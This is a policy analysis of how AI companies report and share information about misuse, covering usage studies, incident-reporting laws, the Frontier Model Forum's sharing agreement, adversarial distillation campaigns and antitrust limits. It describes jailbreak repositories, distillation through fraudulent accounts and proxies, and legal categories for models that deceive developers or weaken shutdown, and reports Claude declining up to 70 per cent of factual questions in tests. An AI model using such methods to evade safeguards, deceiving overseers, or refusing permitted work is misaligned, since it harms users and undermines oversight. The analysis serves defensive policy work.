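OpenAI has published a kind of rate that companies might be expected to keep secret. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had recently announced 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. These users were in distress, not misusing the product, but a company could publish a fraud rate in the same way. If it has already announced its number of users, publishing the share who commit fraud reveals nothing more about its size. More likely reasons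 to withhold that rate are embarrassment and the difficulty of estimating undetected fraud.

### What the usage studies show

AI companies also publish research on ordinary use, which shows how much they will reveal about their mix of customers when the subject is not misuse.

The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI staff. Software sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, and to protect privacy no researcher read the messages. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and by mid-2025 more than 70 per cent of messages had nothing to do with work. The study covers consumer plans and leaves out business accounts and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Excluding banned accounts makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but it removes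 many of the people whose conversations would be most useful for studying misuse.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that uses Clio to match what people do with Claude to a US government list of occupational tasks. The original Clio paper covered only consumers, but in September 2025 Anthropic added a sample of the traffic that businesses send through the API to the index. In that sample, 77 per cent of the traffic involved handing a task over to Claude, compared with about half of conversations in the consumer app. Coding and mathematical tasks made up 44 per cent of the API sample.

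Anthropic publishes business usage only as worldwide totals, but it breaks consumer usage down by country and US state. The business totals show that companies use Claude heavily for code, which competitors surely knew already, but not which countries those companies are in. In the consumer data, Anthropic leaves out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. The same rule would not protect a business customer, because a single insurer can easily send thousands of requests. A table of business use would need a minimum number of customers in each cell.

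OpenAI has disclosed more about its business customers in its marketing. *The State of Enterprise AI*, which it published in December 2025, says that the company's number of customers grew elevenfold in a year in technology, eightfold in health care and sevenfold in manufacturing, and that it operates at the largest scale in professional services, finance and technology. Competitors would want this information, and OpenAI volunteered it because the numbers were flattering. It gave growth rates and a ranking but withheld shares of revenue. Still, a table that ranked the same sectors by number of banned accounts would not obviously reveal more about OpenAI's market. The stronger objection to such a table is that customers would not want their sector to be at the top.

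*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed their questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. The first edition, in 2023, found that no developer disclosed much about how many users it had or which market sectors its model affected.

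Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If that is right, many gaps in what they publish can be explained without any special motive, because nobody is making the companies fill them and doing so takes time.

### Large customers in company accounts

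Listed companies have to reveal some facts about their customers. US accounting rules require them to say if a single customer brings in 10 per cent or more of their revenue, though not who that customer is. Some companies name the customer anyway. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in its 2025 listing documents that Microsoft was the source of 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Companies that list in Hong Kong give the share of revenue that comes from their largest customer and from their five largest, as Zhipu had to when it listed there in January 2026.

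Customers sometimes reveal their own AI use, too. At a conference in October 2025, OpenAI gave awards to customers that had processed 10 billion, 100 billion or a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The consultancy McKinsey posted a picture of its award online, showing that it was a customer and roughly how much it used OpenAI's models. Company B had to work out the same information for the Portuguese insurer.

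This weakens the case for secrecy about the largest customers and about growth. A listed company reports its revenue every quarter, so rivals don't need to estimate its growth from ban counts. The Portuguese insurer, however, will never bring in 10 per cent of an AI company's revenue, and may not want its competitors to know whose model it uses. AI companies therefore have most reason to fear exposing small and medium-sized business customers in narrow categories, and they can protect those customers by merging the categories.

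### What must go to governments

Companies could give governments, in confidence, the information they won't publish. California and the EU already require reports of some incidents, New York will from 2027, and Congress has considered doing the same. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June.

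| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it, and protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State emergency office; public-records requests do not reach the reports |
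| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities; companies may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents that involve the model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office, which must protect trade secrets |
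| AI Incident Reporting Act (US House bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, above thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | 7 days | Commerce Department, which would tell congressional leaders about the worst within 48 hours |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk very narrowly. The term covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

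Several of Anthropic's September cases fall far short of this. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, they accessed the data of roughly 200 organisations through one software supplier. AI agents did nearly all the work in the second theft, but humans generally chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. There is no sign that either theft caused damage near $1 billion. Anthropic told the authorities, industry partners and victims, though SB 53 probably did not require it to.

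The EU code covers much more. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed. Its categories include cyberattacks, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions. That looks like a reportable incident under the code, though a company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of "serious".

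The code's reporting rule is harder to apply to an ordinary scam. Company A must report once it knows or has good reason to suspect that its model played a part in serious harm. The fraud group that moved from A to company B may have ruined several people, which could count as serious harm to property, but A saw only the messages, not the payments. If A bans the group early, there may be no harm to report, even though B needs the script that the group used.

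Each of these laws covers events, so a recurring way of misusing a model does not have to be reported until it causes a large enough event. The reports also go to officials, not to B. California will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, which may help researchers but will come too late to stop a particular fraud group.

More federal rules may follow. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that two Democratic and two Republican senators were introducing a transparency bill for certain AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

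Confidential reporting removes most of the commercial objection to sharing misuse information, because a government office does not compete for customers and SB 53 shields incident reports from the public. Companies also seem willing to go beyond their legal duties, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say they pass findings to the authorities when they consider it appropriate. This suggests that companies withhold information more from fear of competitors or antitrust law than from fear of lawsuits, which would make them wary of telling anyone. But neither company publishes how many cases it passes on or how many it decides not to.

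Federal law requires online services in the United States to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material, however small the case. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many of these reports they send, and neither seems to have lost customers or revealed its market position by doing so. Congress could require similar reports of fraud, but reviewers would find fraud harder to recognise than abusive images because a scam message often reads like any other friendly message.

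## What do AI companies share with each other in private?

A private channel between AI companies could alert them to a fraud group faster than a legal notice, which goes to an official, or a public report, which may appear months after the group has moved on. The leading US companies promised in July 2023 to work towards such a channel, and signed an agreement 20 months later.

### The promise of 2023

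On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including the Forum's six current members, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to work towards sharing information, with each other and with governments, about trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company agreed to set up or join a forum for this purpose. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

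Online platforms use the phrase "trust and safety" for their work against all kinds of abuse, from harassment to scams, so the promise could cover a warning about a romance-scam group. But it had no deadline, and a company could arguably keep it by joining a forum whose members never shared anything.

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Its mandate was to set up trusted and secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

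*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average across the eight commitments was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. These scores are a poor guide to private sharing, because a company could get credit for announcing that it had joined a forum but would get none for warning its rivals every week without disclosing it.

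### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' lawyers and technical experts on what the companies could tell each other. In the meantime, the Forum arranged some early briefings that helped notify researchers at the other companies about OpenAI's published threat reports and several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

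The agreement that the members signed in March 2025 covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it means | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber-threat indicators |
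| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; models that act on their own |

The Forum's definition of a threat covers threats to the model but not to the people someone uses it to harm. The romance-scam group in the earlier example pays for its accounts and asks for friendly messages. It needs no jailbreak, because its requests look like those of a companion app, and friendly conversation is not a capability that endangers society. Company A's lawyer could argue that the group gained unauthorized access by signing up under false names, in which case its card details might count as threat indicators. The script would help company B most, but it is hard to fit into any of the three categories.

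The Frontier Model Forum chose this narrow scope deliberately. It argues that a well-defined set of risks brings together the people who build defences against them, makes the information easier to act on and keeps companies taking part. It also wanted to focus on risks that other channels handle badly. This makes sense for biological weapons, where one missed warning could be disastrous. But fraud harms far more people today, and the agreement mostly leaves it to other channels.

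The agreement therefore fits the five kinds of misuse information very unevenly.

| Kind of misuse information | Does the agreement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Yes, for people who attack or manipulate a model |
| Techniques | Yes for jailbreaks and for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks; apparently not for ordinary scams |
| Case accounts | Partly, where they identify a threat to a model |
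| Rates and counts | No category for them |
| Breakdowns by customer type | No category for them |

Engineers with no commercial worries might well have left out the figures in the last two rows too, since they don't need A's fraud rate to fix a jailbreak. So the omission doesn't prove commercial secrecy, even though these figures could help a rival estimate a company's size or find its customers. It matters more for spotting patterns across the industry. If fraud at each company came mainly through resellers, each might think it had an unusual problem with its own resellers, and the agreement would give them no obvious occasion to compare their figures.

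Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. These include improving their threat detection, testing models, preparing for incidents, closing gaps in their own systems, and generating synthetic training data to correct a known weakness in a model.

These limits address the fear of poaching. If a jailbreak report revealed that A supplies the Portuguese insurer, B's security team would not be allowed to pass the name to B's salespeople. Technical knowledge is harder to confine. A researcher at B who learns how people defeat A's filters also learns something about how the filters work, and will still know it when designing B's next product. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but does not say how it checks what members do with the information or what happens to a member that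 breaks the rules.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols.

A jailbreak repository is a collection of prompts that have defeated a model's safeguards. Sharing one is useful because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on another's. A company that receives a rival's collection can test the prompts on its own model and train the model or its filters to stop those that succeed. The rival can supply the collection without naming who wrote the prompts, which reveals almost nothing about its customers.

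The Forum also used the shared information to produce guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These are requests that a scientist or security engineer may have good reason to make but whose answers would also help an attacker, such as a question about how to test a server for a known flaw. A model that refused all of them would be of little use to defenders. Each company can use the common datasets to check whether its model is too strict or too permissive.

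In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across its member companies. It hasn't published how many items members shared, which members supplied them, or how long a company typically waits before warning the others. It also cites no outside check of its claims.

Without such figures, outsiders cannot rule out free riding. Two members might supply nearly everything while the other four only read it, and the Forum could truthfully publish the same update. The Forum could settle the question by publishing the number of items shared in each category, the number of members that contributed at least one, and the typical delay. Combined totals for the six companies would not expose anyone's customers, though they could embarrass the Forum if only one or two members had contributed.

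### The distillation episode

Adversarial distillation is the only problem where outsiders know something about what the members discussed. A lab trying to copy another lab's model sends it prompts chosen to draw out a particular skill, such as writing code or reasoning through a problem.

Three members disclosed such campaigns in February 2026, and Meserole later cited all three disclosures to Congress.

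| Company | Date | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 February | One campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning |
| OpenAI | 12 February | Accounts linked to employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which reached OpenAI's models through outside services that hid where the requests came from |
| Anthropic | 23 February | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, by DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax |

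Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of them would have looked ordinary on their own, but the links between them revealed the campaigns.

These numbers don't measure how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny part of the data needed to train a large model, but some were more useful than that suggests. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria, and a lab can use such grades to train its own model to give better answers. All three companies also had an interest in making the problem look serious, because they wanted the government's help.

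Anthropic said in its February post that it was passing technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Chinese state media took the report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

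Nobody has published what the three exchanged. Just Security cites a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which lists account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts as useful to share. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. If companies A and B hold the same fingerprint, they know they received the same prompt, without either showing the other any text. But changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so this method catches only distillers who send identical prompts to both companies.

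In written testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026, Meserole explained that training a model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can give it the stronger model's abilities without the safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases it for anyone to download, criminals can use those abilities with no company watching. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

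Just Security also quotes Meserole as saying that antitrust law had made the members cautious even in discussing how to recognise distillation, and that they had not yet discussed how to stop it.

Companies exchange facts to identify distillation. One might tell another that a certain proxy network opens accounts in batches and always asks for worked reasoning in the same format. They might also act together to counter it, for example by both refusing to deal with a certain reseller or both limiting new models to trusted customers for a few months. According to an article in Just Security, jointly limiting new models could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law treats severely.

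A's warning is useful even if the two companies never discuss a joint response, because B can still close accounts on its own. But a distiller can then look for the company with the weakest defences, as Zhipu did after giving up on Fable. Large campaigns continued, and in October OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single one. It is not known whether the exchange through the Forum helped OpenAI find those accounts.

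### Why distillation?

The Bloomberg report came only six weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. No comparable joint effort against scams has become public, although scammers also switch between companies' models and combine them.

Self-interest explains this difference well, because distillation threatens A's own sales, while the losses from scams fall on strangers. A also loses very little by sharing information about distillers. They use false names, and many work in countries where A does not sell its service, so A can share a list of their accounts without revealing anything about its real customers.

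The companies and the Forum give a different reason, which is that distillation endangers national security. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. If distillation is a major reason the gap is closing, it gives hostile governments and criminals dangerous tools months earlier.

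The dates give this account some support. Almost a year before the February disclosures, the Forum had limited its agreement to risks to national security and public safety, which covered distillation by Chinese labs but not romance scams. The companies also discussed other threats before distillation. Their early briefings included OpenAI's threat reports, which then mostly described hackers and covert influence operations.

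But national security is also at stake when a foreign state's hackers use an American model to break into American networks. The agreement covers that too, but nobody has reported three rivals working together against it. They may have done so quietly, since the Forum doesn't publish what it handles. Self-interest seems the more likely reason the work on distillation has been so fast and prominent, with national security making it easier to justify to lawyers and politicians.

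Either way, the episode weakens the claim that antitrust law explains the silence about other misuse, since the law was the same for every subject. If the companies' lawyers could approve a conversation about how to recognise distillers, they could presumably approve one about how to recognise romance scammers, which involves the same sort of facts and has less to do with competition between AI developers. Companies may be having such conversations without announcing them.

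### Direct exchanges

Some sharing certainly takes place outside the Forum. Anthropic told the other labs whose models the dating-app network had used, and a competitor can receive such a message without belonging to any organization.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025 each gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions.

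Both companies published these results even though they were awkward for each of them. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while promising to keep access open for safety tests. Competitors can therefore keep a safety exchange separate from a commercial dispute. But the people in these tests were invented, so each company learned how its rival's model behaves and nothing about who had been misusing it.

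The contacts widened a year later. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He added that the three did not need an antitrust waiver to do so. By the end of the month they were reportedly planning their own standards body (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

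Lehane's remark is hard to reconcile with Meserole's testimony three months earlier that antitrust law had led Forum members to avoid discussing how to counter distillation. They can both be right if the September talks were about safety standards rather than joint action against particular companies. Lehane also had a reason to play down the need for a waiver, because US antitrust regulators were already showing scepticism about granting one. Still, if OpenAI believes that three competitors can coordinate on safety under the present law, it can't easily cite that law as a reason for not warning them about a fraud group.

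### Who is left out

A banned user could turn to the models of several companies outside the Forum, which has six members. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller developer. If A bans a group and warns the Forum, the group can carry on at any of these companies, because they will not have received the warning.

In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it said it was still working on expansion and exploring ways to share with governments. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* lists no update after May, and the Forum has not named any company that has joined the pilot.

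Expansion has drawbacks, which may be one reason for the delay. A collection of working jailbreaks is dangerous if it leaks, and each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. A small developer may also have little to offer in return, at least at first. These objections are weaker for descriptions of scams, which would do much less damage if they leaked.

The most recent promises to the White House do not fill the gap. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four steps each company should take: set up internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee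 oversee all this. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

None of the four steps requires a company to tell another company about misuse. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could exchange warnings at those meetings, but they have not promised to. In December they agreed on deadlines for carrying out the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines concerns sharing between companies, although sharing was one of the eight commitments in 2023.

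The accord and the Forum's agreement also bind different companies. Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

| Company | Forum's sharing agreement | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes |

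The accord's external auditors could know more than any of the companies. If A and B hired the same firm, and it looked at their misuse records while checking their controls, its staff might notice the same fraud group in both. But auditors normally promise each client confidentiality, so the firm could not tell either company unless both agreed.

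## Does antitrust law stop AI companies from sharing?

Lawyers who tell a company's safety team not to warn a competitor are usually thinking of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", but almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less are illegal per se, meaning that a court will not consider evidence that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also brings a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful agreement would have brought the same benefit.

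A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times the loss, plus legal fees. The Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing as a crime, and managers can go to prison for up to ten years. Sharing a jailbreak is very different from price-fixing, but a company lawyer gains little by approving sharing one with a competitor and would get the blame if it led to a lawsuit.

### A century of cases about swapped information

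In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent their trade association a report of every sale, with the price and the buyer's name. The association circulated the reports and urged members not to produce too much. The Supreme Court found the scheme illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed makers of wooden floors to exchange average costs and sales reports. The reports covered only completed sales and no longer identified individual mills, and the trade press published the figures.

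The Court decided *Cement Manufacturers* on the same day, and its facts are much closer to the romance-scam group's. Cement makers promised contractors a fixed price for all the cement a particular building needed. When the market price rose, some contractors ordered cement for one building from several makers and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers checked building sites and shared what they found, along with lists of customers who were behind on their payments. The Court held that competitors may share information that protects them from fraud. It mattered that the makers had not agreed how to use the information, so each decided for itself whom to supply.

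In *Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against eighteen makers of cardboard boxes that told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. Together they made about 90 per cent of shipments from the south-eastern United States. They had not agreed on prices, but the Court found that the exchange kept prices from falling in a market with few large sellers and nearly identical products. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that the result depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, an appeals court considered whether the information was current, whether it could be traced to particular companies, and whether the public could see it too.

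The Portuguese insurer illustrates the harm in these cases. Suppose A charges the insurer a million euros a year, and B considers offering the same service for 900,000. If A and B send each other quarterly tables of misuse by customer type, A will soon notice that the insurer has moved, and can retaliate by offering a lower price to one of B's large customers. B knows this, so it may never make the offer, and the insurer keeps paying a million. A's sales staff would object to sharing the table because B could use it to take the customer, while the antitrust authorities would object because A and B could use it to avoid competing for each other's customers.

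### Five kinds of information, five answers

| Kind of misuse information | Closest precedent | Likely result if A tells B in private |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The cement makers' warnings about dishonest contractors | Lawful, if each company decides for itself which accounts to close |
| Techniques | Technical cyber-threat information, which the authorities cleared in 2014 | Lawful |
| Case accounts | The same two | Lawful, provided A leaves out the names of innocent business customers |
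| Rates and counts | The floor makers' averages | Lawful as old industry totals, less certain as current figures for each company |
| Breakdowns by customer type | The hardwood producers' reports of who bought what | Risky, especially if detailed and recent |

If company A shares a jailbreak technique with company B, B learns nothing about what A charges, how much it sells or what it will launch next. Sharing the technique also makes both companies' products safer, which is the kind of benefit that counts under the rule of reason. A breakdown of A's customers has most of the features that worried the courts. It is current, it belongs to one identifiable company, the public can't see it, and only a few large companies would exchange it. It also does little to help B stop a scam.

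Sharing indicators of misuse is safe only while each company decides separately how to act on them. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, and would have been one even if the copying broke the law. So one company can tell another which accounts it has closed for distillation, but if the two agree to refuse anyone on a common list, their agreement starts to resemble the designers' boycott. A job seeker who lost access to both services because of a wrongly flagged résumé would make a sympathetic plaintiff.

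### Safe harbours that no longer exist

For almost thirty years, companies that wanted to pool figures had a rule of thumb. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, wrote it in 1993 for hospitals that surveyed each other's prices and wages. Lawyers in other industries adopted it as well. The authorities promised not to challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met four conditions:

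- a third party managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five competitors contributed to each published figure;
- no contributor accounted for more than 25 per cent of a figure, and nobody could work out any one contributor's data from the results.

The Justice Department withdrew this "safety zone" in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. One reason was that modern software can extract useful information about competitors even from old, pooled data.

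AI companies would have struggled to qualify anyway. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum's six members pool their counts of fraud bans, and their shares of the total (invented numbers) are 45, 20, 15, 10, 6 and 4 per cent. There are enough contributors, but the largest company's share is far above the limit. The company with 20 per cent can subtract its own bans from the total, and more than half of the remainder belongs to the largest company. Adding small developers would hardly help, because they have too few bans to reduce the largest company's share much. A figure for a narrow category, such as insurers in Portugal, might have only two contributors.

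A survey outside the safety zone was not illegal for that reason alone. The companies lost the general assurance from the antitrust agencies that they would not challenge it, and had to rely on the rule of reason. The safety zone covered exchanges of price and cost information, so companies did not need it to share jailbreaks.

Broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two authorities published in 2000, have also been withdrawn. They advised that sharing information was more worrying if it covered prices, costs, output or plans, if it was current, or if it came from one company rather than a pooled total. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

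The authorities have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. Just Security reports that several research groups, including RAND and the Mercatus Center, responded by asking for guidance on AI security. In April 2026 the Trump administration also promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But no guidance on AI had appeared by the summer, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

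### Europe

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and companies that break either law can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In 2023, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority revised their guidance on exchanges of information.

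Two European Court of Justice cases resemble the choices AI companies face. In 1998 the Court upheld a ban on an information exchange among UK tractor suppliers, who had used vehicle registrations to track each other's sales in small areas. Four of the suppliers held about four-fifths of the market. In 2006 the Court considered a Spanish register in which lenders shared borrowers' debts and defaults. It saw no objection in principle, as long as the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied a record, and all lenders could use it on equal terms.

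A shared list of confirmed fraudsters looks more like the Spanish register than the tractor exchange. But the market for the most capable AI models is concentrated, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Its lawyers therefore could not rely on the 2006 ruling unless the Forum opened the list to other developers. A description of a scam script raises neither problem because it contains nothing commercially sensitive.

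### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies in other industries had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers had been warning clients against sharing threat information with competitors, and issued a joint statement to reassure companies. The agencies said that threat information, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans, and that they did not regard antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing. The Justice Department had already told an electricity research institute in 2000 that it did not intend to challenge the institute's plan for exchanging such information.

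A statement by federal authorities cannot stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, so Congress passed the 2015 Cybersecurity Act. Under the Act, private companies do not break antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators or help each other against cyberattacks for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans. Just Security concludes that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal but made the law far clearer.

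The Act helps AI companies with only part of their problem. If A finds hackers using its model to break into a hospital's network, it can share the hackers' network addresses with B under the Act. A romance scam is different because the scammers don't break into any computer system. Congress also excluded actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. It is therefore uncertain whether the Act covers distillation through fake accounts, and even more uncertain whether it covers a scammer whose only offence against A is breaking its usage rules.

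The Act also keeps reaching its expiry date. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it until the end of January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). A spending law then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). Defense One (2026) reported in September that the House had passed a stopgap extending it to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew it until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

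Sharing threat information remained legal during the six weeks without the Act, and companies went back to relying on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. But a legal team will find it hard to build a permanent system around a protection if it has to check every few months whether that protection still exists.

### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate, with a companion effort in the House. It borrows the wording of the 2015 Act and applies it to AI. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" without breaking antitrust law. There are six such risks:

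- a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or a company it controls, steals, distils, weaponizes or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI substantially helps someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI causes serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
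- AI improves itself in a way that could lead to any of the above;
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access or use that could lead to any of the above, or that benefits a covered nation.

The purpose must be exclusive, meaning that no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serves any other purpose. This requirement could hinder sharing even about distillation, the problem the sponsors care about most. A company that sends a rival a list of distillers' accounts protects both national security and its own sales. A plaintiff could argue that protecting sales from a cheap Chinese competitor was a substantial part of the purpose.

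The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relies on it must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the exemption requires. This discourages abuse, but the protection may not take effect until a lawsuit is well under way. A cautious lawyer will therefore find the exemption less reassuring than the 2015 Act, which has no comparable clause.

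The receiving company may use the information only for security, much as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement already requires, and must set up reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses.

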